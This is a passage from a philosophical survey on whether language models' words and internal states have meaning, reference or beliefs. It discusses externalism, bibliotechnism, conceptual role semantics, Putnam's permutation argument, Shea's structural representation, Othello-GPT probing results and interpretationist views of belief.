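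Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit attitudes. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. For example, the token "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or sports equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and its vectors don't indicate which kind of data they encode. Finally, training teaches a model only which tokens are likely to follow which.

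They accept that people can refer by deferring to others. If Sita overhears "a bat is stuck in the window" and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck there. Her report gets its meaning from the other speaker's intention. But they think deference requires an implicit attitude. Lucy defers to the website because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and this concept explains her later use of the name. If she called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They conclude that models can't defer because they can't have such concepts, and that the history of the words models use doesn't enable them to refer.

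Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's answers seem meaningful, and are often useful, because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it names the bat, there is no fact about whether it meant the animal. Readers assume it did because this makes the answer relevant and informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

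Their claim about "bat", like the one about "Muhammad", holds only for the vector the network starts with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that researchers made networks sensitive to context partly because older systems represented "bank" the same way for rivers and money. When a vector reflects the animal sense of "bat" and helps determine the next words, its connection to those words looks rather like the connection between Sita's concept and her speech.

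Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a vector isn't a concept because it has no content. But causal theorists and teleosemanticists dispute the claim that no state of a model has content, and facts about tokens and training don't settle it. The blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* makes the related point about such arguments that no individual step in the firing of neurons has intentions either, even though people do.

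The case of Sita's bat shows that a speaker's intention can override the reading that the context suggests, but it also doesn't show that intentions are always necessary. When there is no intention, the context alone might settle which reading is right, as a question about flying mammals seems to. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what people say afterwards can also help determine what a word referred to.

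Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a model usually picks its next token partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita's choice of words varies too, but the alternatives all express the same thought. If a model answers "Canberra" on one occasion and "Sydney" on another, we have reason to doubt that it has a settled belief about Australia's capital, but not that the two names refer to two cities.

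### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, according to which models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A biographer who writes "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, and so does the word in every copy of the book. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier, the word in the accidental copies refers to him too. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and the copies' reference derivative.

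Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which a photocopier can't do. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to examine whether such sentences have meaning. One program picks words at random from its source text and copies them out. Each copied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing because the words came together by accident. A second program takes a real sentence and swaps one name for another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

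They suggest that models reliably preserve intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A rough test of whether a model is sensitive to intelligibility is whether it would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Language models appear to pass this test. Their new sentences can therefore have derivative meaning, since they inherit both their words and the way those words fit together from people.

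Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings, and the statistics were the same, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. That is true, but the texts would still have been intelligible to the people who wrote them, even though they meant something different. An externalist would expect this result, because the example is another version of Twin Earth, with the same weights and different references.

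New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before.

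In their second case, a model draws something new out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a castle, calls the left-hand tower "Blip" and says that Blip has a flag. If the flag is on the other tower, the sentence is false. But "Blip" can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because the tower didn't exist until the model drew it.

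Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could explain these references. They argue that feedback from raters can't be essential, because models without it could probably do the task well enough. The prompt's author may intend the new name to refer to something, but a program could have produced the same prompt at random. Readers can supply an interpretation, but they can also do that for marks made by the wind. Cappelen and Dever would reply that an interpretation counts only if it gives the reader knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, in a way that sounds like "rain". We could learn about the weather from its croak, but the croak wouldn't be a word.

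They conclude that novel reference would be easy to explain if models had intentions, as interpretationists may say they do. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp prefers to appeal to a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might get from processing its inputs and its own earlier output.

A bibliotechnist might answer that inherited words are enough to introduce a new one. "Left-hand" and "tower" already have meanings, and English has a standard way of naming things by description, as when the police name an unknown killer. This answer works fairly well for Blip, if producing the right sentence is enough to name something. It works less well for Marion Starlight, because much of the description also fits Saint-Just, Robespierre's ally, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not Saint-Just,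 something besides the description may have to explain why. One candidate is an internal state that guided the whole passage. Researchers could look for such a state, but they would need a theory of content to say it was about Robespierre.

### People who keep a name going and people who only use it

The philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that speakers can preserve a name's reference just by intending to. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island. He and those who learned the name from him meant to follow existing usage, yet the name now refers to the island.

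In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans explained names through shared practices, each with a body of information that people associate with the name's bearer. Producers deal directly with the bearer, can recognise it and add new information. Consumers, such as everyone who uses "Aristotle" today, only draw on what the producers have supplied. They depend on producers but are still full users of the name.

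Grindrod argues that language models are consumers in naming practices. They evidently store the kind of information that belongs to these practices, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase or expand their answers. Even early models could often use a sentence to classify a name as standing for a person, a place or an organisation. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because many names have several bearers. Grindrod considers a version of the account without this requirement, in which other factors, such as the later conversation, determine which practice is in use.

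Evans's distinction between a name's producers, who deal directly with the thing named, and its consumers, who don't, helps with Putnam's complaint that none of a text-only model's words connects to perception or action. A person in Oslo who has never visited Australia is a consumer of "Canberra" but a producer of the names of her friends and her street, whereas a text-only model isn't a producer of any name. On Evans's account, though, "Canberra" keeps referring to the city because somebody in the community deals with the city directly. The account doesn't require every consumer to be a producer of some other name. Someone who shares Putnam's intuition may want to add this requirement, but would need a reason for it beyond the fact that all human speakers happen to meet it.

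The line between producers and consumers isn't sharp. Grindrod notes that an influential historian could change how the name "Aristotle" is used by spreading a falsehood, and that models could have a similar effect if they had enough influence. An AI agent that creates a file, names it and later checks its contents looks like a producer of that one name, since it deals with the file directly.

Grindrod reaches the same conclusion from Millikan's account of language, which differs from her account of mental states. People keep reproducing a word because doing so helps speakers and hearers coordinate, and the word's meaning depends on this history, not on what each speaker has in mind. A model reproduces "Canberra" in certain contexts because it has learned the patterns this history left in its training text, whereas an ant that traced the word would reproduce it only by coincidence.

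### Reference without belief

A word can refer even if whatever produced it has no beliefs. For example, "Canberra" on a photocopy refers to the city, though the photocopier believes nothing. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald distinguish between an inscription referring to something and an agent referring to it, and suggest that only the agent may need beliefs and desires. Grindrod likewise holds that a model's sentences are meaningful but doubts that its internal states have content of their own.

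Externalism about belief doesn't close this gap, because Burge's example starts with a believer. The patient already thinks something is wrong with his thigh, and the community's use of "arthritis" affects which disease he thinks it is. Lucy, too, already has beliefs about mathematics when she comes across Peano's name. A community can help determine what a belief is about, but something else has to make it a belief. If a language model has a state that works as a belief about Australia's capital, externalism gives us a reason to think the state is about Canberra, even though the model's information about the city comes only from what other people wrote and may be wrong in many details.

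## The view that content lies in role and structure

Burge's patient was wrong about where arthritis can occur, but he could still reason with the concept. He knew that arthritis is a painful disease that doctors treat, so he went to see a doctor. According to conceptual role semantics, connections like these give a concept its content. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. If that is right, a language model has another way to get content, because text is full of connections between concepts.

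### What a concept does

The theory goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block later developed it as an account of mental states, and Block recommended it to cognitive scientists in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986).

Logical words are the clearest case. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND, which stands for conjunction if it plays this part in inference:

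1. Accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting P AND Q.
2. Accepting P AND Q leads to accepting P, and also to accepting Q.

We can teach the concept of conjunction without pointing at one. "Capital" has a messier role, but we can describe some of it. Someone who has the concept and learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia will infer that Canberra is a city and will normally expect the parliament to be there.

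A thought's role includes what it actually leads to and what it would lead to in other circumstances. It doesn't include every effect. Block points out that happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, an effect that has nothing to do with what they mean.

It is hard to tell whether a language model is making inferences or only associating words. The word "salt" makes "pepper" more likely, but nobody infers from the presence of salt that there is pepper. Millière and Buckner question whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. Behaviour can partly settle this question. Suppose we tell a model that an imaginary country has moved its capital from one town to another, and the model then puts the parliament and the embassies in the new town. Its states then play part of the inferential role of the concept "capital". However, a person who accepts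 P and accepts Q but refuses to accept "P and Q" has made a mistake, and it is harder to say what would make the same transition a mistake in a model. A defender of the role view could appeal to the functions that training has given the model's states, but this would borrow from teleosemantics.

### Whether the role reaches into the world

The narrow version of the theory holds that only the links among concepts or expressions determine their content. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions, and he concludes, against Searle, that syntax is enough for semantics.

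The wide version also counts links to perception and action. Seeing drops on the window leads someone to think it is raining, and that thought leads her to pick up an umbrella. Sellars distinguished such moves from moves within language, as Putnam later did with his entry and exit rules. *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics* (Harman, 1987) is a well-known defence of the wide version, in which a concept's role extends to things outside the thinker's head.

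A text-only model can meet only the narrow version. It has inputs and outputs, and one might call reading a token a sort of perception, but this links its states to words, not rain. Millière and Buckner note that Block's original formulation places concepts between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) finds the same requirement in inferentialism more generally, since even a theory that puts inference first needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

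The wide version implies that a text-only model lacks more of some concepts than of others, not that all its concepts are empty. Most of what people do with "prime number" is inference and calculation, which a model can do in text, but much of what they do with "umbrella" is physical, such as opening one when it rains. "Canberra" falls in between, since a person in Oslo who has only read about the city could still recognise a photograph of its parliament or book a flight there. A model with image inputs and access to a booking website also has links of this kind.

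### Piantadosi and Hill's case for meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used conceptual role semantics to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They say the argument assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to. But "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although they have no obvious referents. We can also think of things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, and things that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. We can even reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would presumably live in the Presidio.

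Piantadosi and Hill make a similar point about ordinary objects. A postage stamp doesn't have to look like the ones we know. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so knowing the term can't mean knowing a list of its referents. They suggest that we instead know a stamp's role, as something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, we understood at once that people could buy stamps with them.

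Another example, from Block, is the equation *f* = *m* · *a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say much about what these quantities ultimately are, yet their thoughts about the equation aren't meaningless.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model such roles because people's use of concepts produced the text. Similarly, we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also draw a comparison with a mathematical result from 1980, when Packard and colleagues showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a series of measurements along just one. Text may likewise preserve more of the structure of thought than one would expect from a string of words. Another comparison is with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes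 of proteins. It has never received a zinc ion as input, but the shapes it predicts often have room for one in exactly the right place.

Whether a given model has learned the roles is then an empirical question about how its internal states relate to one another.

The examples show that a concept can have content without having a referent, but not that a whole system of concepts could have content if none of them had referents. Anyone who can think of an aphid-sized accordion already has the concepts "aphid" and "accordion", which both refer to things. The stamp example has a similar limit, because the role defines what counts as a stamp only if "letter" and "payment" already have content. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect that perception and action would enrich a model's concepts.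 In their view, people who didn't know that water is H₂O still meant something by "water", and the octopus, which has never seen a coconut, may mean something by "coconut".

This picture of gradual enrichment leads to a problem that philosophers discuss under the name of holism. If all of a concept's connections contribute to its content, any change to them changes the content. Suppose Maria learns that Canberra has an artificial lake and Tom never does. Their concepts of Canberra would then differ, and strictly, they would express different beliefs with "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Every round of further training would also replace all of a model's concepts with new ones. One reply is that only some connections matter, such as the one between "capital" and "city", but philosophers have not agreed on how to pick them out. Another is that communication only needs contents to be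 similar. The second reply is enough for most purposes, and it makes the comparison between people and models a matter of degree.

### Cities and stones

A worse problem for the narrow version is that different subject matters can have the same structure. Suppose a system has three internal states, *o*, *p* and *r*, and a relation R that holds among them as shown in the first column below. We could take the states to represent Oslo, Paris and Rome, or equally well three stones that weigh 3, 2 and 1 kilograms.

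| In the system | Read as cities | Read as stones |
|---|---|---|
| R(*o*, *p*) | Oslo is north of Paris | The 3 kg stone is heavier than the 2 kg stone |
| R(*p*, *r*) | Paris is north of Rome | The 2 kg stone is heavier than the 1 kg stone |
| R(*o*, *r*) | Oslo is north of Rome | The 3 kg stone is heavier than the 1 kg stone |

Nothing in the system favours one reading over the other. Goldstein and Levinstein make the general point that several networks of properties could stand in the same structural relations, so structure alone doesn't settle which of them a mental state refers to.

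Piantadosi and Hill's own example, that force equals mass times acceleration, has the same structure as the law that voltage equals current times resistance. Someone who knew only that one quantity is the product of two others couldn't tell whether the subject was mechanics or electricity.

The natural response is to add more connections. For example, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, which rules out resistance because resistance isn't a rate of change. Similarly, Oslo is a port, which rules out any stone. A model that has read trillions of words has learned a vast number of such connections, and it seems unlikely that anything other than our world would fit them all.

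### Reassigning every word at once

But a rival reading is always available, however many connections we add. The mathematician Max Newman made a version of this point in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if there are enough things, some relation among them will always have the required structure. So if we know only that the world has that structure, we know little more than how many things there are. In the second chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam applied a related argument to language.

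Start with the ordinary interpretation I, which assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each predicate. Now choose any reshuffling π of the things in the world, so that π sends each thing to exactly one thing and leaves nothing out. Define a new interpretation I* by reshuffling everything that I assigns:

I*(name) = π(I(name))

I*(predicate) = {π(*x*) : *x* ∈ I(predicate)}

For a relation such as "north of", apply π to both members of each pair.

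For example, let π swap Canberra with the Eiffel Tower and leave everything else alone. The name "Canberra" now refers to the Eiffel Tower. The predicate "is a capital" applies to the Eiffel Tower and to every capital except Canberra, so "Canberra is a capital" is still true. The predicate "is a tower" applies to the city of Canberra and to every tower except the Eiffel Tower, so "Canberra is a tower" is still false.

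The same holds in general. A simple sentence is true on the ordinary interpretation if the thing named is in the predicate's set. Since π moves the thing and the set together and never merges two things into one, the sentence is true on the new interpretation in the same cases. Longer sentences get their truth values from simpler ones, and words like "every" and "some" still range over the same things. So every sentence keeps its truth value, and every valid inference stays valid. Putnam arranged his version so that sentences also keep their truth values in every possible situation. In the actual situation, his reinterpretation has "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees.

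If content depended only on links between sentences, then, no amount of text could make a model's word "Canberra" refer to the city rather than the tower. But the same would be true of us, and Putnam was writing about human language. For people, the obvious reply is that towers in Paris don't cause anyone to say "Canberra". Putnam objected that this reply consists of more sentences, in which we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. The philosopher David Lewis answered in 1984 that this objection misreads the causal theory, which says that reference depends on what causes what, not on whether a sentence about causes comes out true.

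Lewis's answer to Putnam is convincing, but it helps the wide version of conceptual role semantics more than the narrow one, which gives a defender of text-only models no causal links to appeal to. Lewis's own solution doesn't need causal links. He proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. For example, being a capital is more natural than being either the Eiffel Tower or a capital other than Canberra. According to Lewis, our words refer to whatever best combines fitting what we say with being natural, so "is a capital" refers to being a capital. Since naturalness is a feature of the world and not of the thinker, it could help to fix what a model's states are about, even if the model had no other contact with the world.

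Naturalness doesn't decide between the cities and the stones, because being heavier is at least as natural as being further north. More structure helps. Oslo is further from Paris than Paris is from Rome, and we could find stones whose weights match that too. But each added fact about climate, language and history makes a natural match among stones less likely. We therefore need rich structure to exclude natural rivals that don't fit, as well as naturalness to exclude rivals that fit only because someone contrived them. Together they fail only where two natural subjects share all the structure, as H₂O and XYZ do in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

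Lewis's explanation of why reference should favour natural properties depends on disputed metaphysics. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists prefer to look at how the system uses its internal structure.

### A match that the system uses

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses an example to explain why a structural match isn't enough for representation. Before the Survey of India produced its maps, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already had the same structure as India's towns and rivers, if we pair them up the right way. The surveyors still achieved something, because a reader can see distances on a paper map, and distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

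Shea defines a structural correspondence between a relation V on internal states and a relation H on things in the world. There must be a function *f* that pairs each state with a thing, such that for any two states

V(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ H(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

Newman's objection applies here too, because such correspondences are trivial to construct. Any four internal states can be paired at random with four macaques ranked by dominance. If we then define a relation V that holds between two states whenever the first one's macaque outranks the second one's, V has the same structure as the dominance ranking by definition.

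A correspondence gives states their content, on Shea's account, only if it meets further conditions:

1. The system's processing responds systematically to V.
2. H and the things it relates matter to the tasks that the system performs.
3. The correspondence helps to explain how the system succeeds at those tasks.

His main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots also tend to activate each other, and when the rat is resting they fire in sequences that correspond to routes. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In a simplified version, a rat runs through several sequences and takes the route that corresponds to the shortest one. A relation between cells would then stand in for distance on the ground, and the rat would reach its food because that relation matches the actual distances.

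Vervet monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes correspond to an order of height above the ground, since eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. But a monkey that hears one call doesn't compare it with the others, so this order doesn't represent anything, even though each call represents a predator.

Shea's conditions also rule out most of the permuted interpretations. A rat finds food because its cells match the layout of places, and a contrived relation that pairs some of those places with asteroids would not explain the rat's success. Shea needs only an account of what matters to a particular system, not a general theory of which properties are natural.

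### Whether a language model uses the match

Williams applies this account to models trained on text. Researchers have found many correspondences between these models' activations and the world. For instance, the similarities among the activations that colour words produce partly mirror the similarities among the colours. Williams warns that the model may not be using this match. The way people write about colours such as turquoise and navy also mirrors the similarities among them, so the model could be using a match with the text, and the match with the colours would be a side effect.

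To show that a model uses a correspondence, one must first show that its processing responds to the internal relation. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who gave models France and Paris as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, its answer tended to change from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than this description suggests. Still, the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector seems to affect the answer.

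It is harder to show that the model succeeds because this relation matches the facts about capitals. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail to name the capital but would correctly predict what people write. Williams, like the teleosemanticists, uses the model's training to decide which of these is its task. But even a model whose only task is prediction might use the real capitals. To imitate someone bad at geography, it could start from the true answer and then change it.

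Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses its match with the world or its match with patterns in text. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and, separately, to match the pairs of names that occur together most often in text. The two sets differ, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". The model would be using whichever match improved its performance more when made closer. For a model with only pretraining, better performance would mean giving a higher probability to the words that people write. For a model also trained on human feedback, it would mean giving more true answers.

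A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations away from the values the probes associated with the city's real position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped slightly. This suggests that the models were using something that corresponds to geography. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival match with word statistics. They also scored the answers against the facts, although neither model had been trained with human feedback.

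### From Othello to orbits

The best evidence that a network can use a structural match came in 2022 and 2023 from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from the network's activations. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square from one colour to the other, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network couldn't have been repeating a game from its training data.

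Othello-GPT therefore comes close to meeting Shea's conditions. Its processing responds to the internal board, and its moves are legal because that board matches the real one. The match is easier to establish than in Williams's cases because the rules of Othello are exact. But as Goldstein and Levinstein observe, those rules are rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, so success at Othello is little evidence that a network could represent physical things.

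In 2024 other researchers studied how the network keeps track of the board. It seems to combine a very large number of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than use one compact procedure, and the resulting prediction is usually right. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make the network's behaviour look less psychological. The edits still change the network's moves in the right way, so the finding doesn't refute the claim that it represents the squares, but it does count against the idea that it has a single coherent model of the game. Millière and Buckner mention a further standard, common in cognitive science, that a model of the world should support planning. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves the way the rat appears to run through routes.

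Results in other domains have been just as mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from systems with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in the geometric arrangement that the mathematics predicts. But they also report that Vafa and colleagues tested networks on navigation and logic puzzles as well as Othello, and found that networks could perform well even when their internal models were far from coherent.

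In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the simulated orbits of planets. It learned to predict where a planet would go next. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the force acting on a planet, which can be calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. The network's answers didn't follow that law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers concluded that it had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than the mechanics behind the orbits.

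On a structural account, this result limits what the network's states could be about. Its predictions may succeed because something inside it matches the paths of planets, but their success doesn't depend on anything inside it matching gravity. Johannes Kepler, in a somewhat similar position, described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and his beliefs were still about planets.

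## The view that to have beliefs is to be well explained by them

We credit Kepler with beliefs about planets because those beliefs explain what he calculated and wrote, even though nobody knows what went on in his brain. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is nothing more than being explained by them in this way. On their view, a text-only model could have beliefs about Canberra even if researchers never found an internal state that was about the city.

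### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies them to chatbots. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to predict, for example, that a dropped cup will fall. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its needs, its history and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pond will probably walk to it, unless it has also seen a predator there. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively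 from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

This view need not make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we can already predict that from physics, so Dennett says we gain nothing by giving the lectern beliefs. A chess program is different, because in practice we can predict its next move only by asking what it is trying to do.

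Dennett also thought we shouldn't attribute more specific beliefs than the predictions require. We can treat a thermostat as believing that something is too cold, but not that a room is, since the same device could control an oven. He then imagined connecting the thermostat to the house in more ways, with eyes to notice shivering people and ears to hear them say how cold they were, and giving it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its beliefs would fit. A text-only model has a vast amount of geographical information but no eyes, so Dennett's rule leaves it unclear how specific its beliefs are.

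In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why beliefs aren't merely in the eye of the interpreter. A pattern is really there if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose we ask a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions that depend on which city is Australia's capital, and the right answer is "yes" to half of them. Listing the model's answers takes 1,000 bits. If we say instead that it believes the capital is Canberra, we need to list only the exceptions. When a fraction *q* of the answers are exceptions, this takes about 1,000 × H(*q*) bits, where

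H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

With 20 exceptions, the list takes about 141 bits, which is a large saving. With 300 it takes about 881 bits, and with 500 we save nothing. The pattern is a matter of degree, and Dennett held that belief is too. He also accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to settle which of them was right.

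### Lewis and Davidson on the right interpretation

If we could attribute any beliefs and desires we liked to someone, we could explain any behavior. We could say that a man who opens his umbrella in the rain wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas let water through. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises this problem for language models and concludes that we need some standard of what a rational system ought to believe.

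David Lewis proposed such standards in 1974. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis held that we should interpret Karl as believing roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, as having desires that make sense given his life, and as having good reasons for what he does. Unlike Dennett, Lewis thought that a belief is an inner state with a certain causal role. If nothing inside Karl played that role, he would have no beliefs, even if we could predict his behavior well by treating him as if he had them.

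Donald Davidson started from the problem of interpreting someone whose language we don't know. If Kurt tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, we can guess what the sentence means, but only by assuming that Kurt usually notices the weather and tells the truth about it. We therefore have to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together.

In later essays Davidson added that thought needs what he called triangulation, in which a speaker and an interpreter respond to each other and to a shared world. When a child learns the word "table", her response has many causes, including the table, the light from it and the activity of her nerves. The teacher also responds to the table, and to what the child says about it. Davidson thought that the child's word is about the table, not her nerves, because the table is the cause that her response and the teacher's share.

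A text-only model doesn't seem to triangulate on anything outside text. When a woman in Canberra asks it about the city's lake, she responds both to the lake and to the model's words, but the model responds only to her words. They have only the text on the screen in common. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, lists Davidson among the philosophers whose views imply that a machine's words don't refer to things in the world.

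Like Putnam's demand for perception and action, Davidson's condition is plausible only for a speaker's language as a whole, since people today have beliefs about Aristotle without having triangulated on him. A text-only model fails even that version. But the condition also implies that dogs have no beliefs, because they have no language in which to interpret anyone. Davidson accepted this, but people who find it hard to believe have reason to doubt that triangulation is necessary. Triangulation would still be one good way to settle which cause a state is about. For a text-only model, this would have to be settled in some other way, such as through Lewis's preference for natural properties.

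### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes dispositionalism, a closely related view that does not involve an interpreter. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. A tourist who wants to see Australia's parliament and believes it is in Canberra will tend to buy a ticket to Canberra.

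For Eric Schwitzgebel, a belief is a tendency to draw certain conclusions and have certain conscious experiences, as well as to act in certain ways. Someone who believes that Australia's parliament is in Canberra, for example, would tend to feel surprised to hear that it is in Sydney. Someone with only some of the tendencies that make up a belief is a borderline case. In one of his examples, Ben has learned that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly keeps driving towards it on his way to work. Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't insist that Ben either does or doesn't believe that the bridge is closed.

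On this account, a language model without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that few theories of belief require experience, and that Schwitzgebel doesn't show that a theory explains more by including it. The idea of a borderline case is useful even if belief doesn't require experience. A model might name Canberra as Australia's capital whenever someone asks, but send a visitor to Sydney to watch a debate in parliament. Describing both tendencies would be more informative than deciding whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital.

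### From a chatbot's answers to its beliefs

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). As Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote them, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For the Canberra example, the procedure might go like this:

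1. Suppose that the model is rational, wants to give helpful and accurate answers, and believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. Predict that it will name Canberra, correct a user who says "Sydney", tell a diplomat where to look for an embassy, and mark "Sydney" as a wrong answer in a quiz.
3. Check these predictions, and compare them with those of a rival hypothesis, such as that the model only repeats common phrases about Canberra.

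Frankish tried something similar with ChatGPT 3.5. It gave Berdychiv, in Ukraine, as the place where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married. Its later answers were that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally should go there to see where her favourite author was married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But ChatGPT also uses the conversation so far to generate each reply, so it could have taken the later answers from its first one. In another trial it gave Paris as the place. The test is therefore better evidence of a belief that lasts for one conversation than of a settled belief from training.

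It is also doubtful whether models are rational enough. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will assign incoherent probabilities. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.10 to win exactly $1. But people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires only that treating a system as rational predicts its behaviour sufficiently well. Goldstein and Levinstein, who treat stable dispositions to act as one test for whether a model has a mind, found the evidence inconclusive.

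Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a stronger conclusion by a different route in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They begin with ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does:

1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. Something that answers questions in this way knows things, and something that makes suggestions acts intentionally.
3. Whatever knows something believes it, and whatever acts intentionally has desires and intentions.
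4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions.

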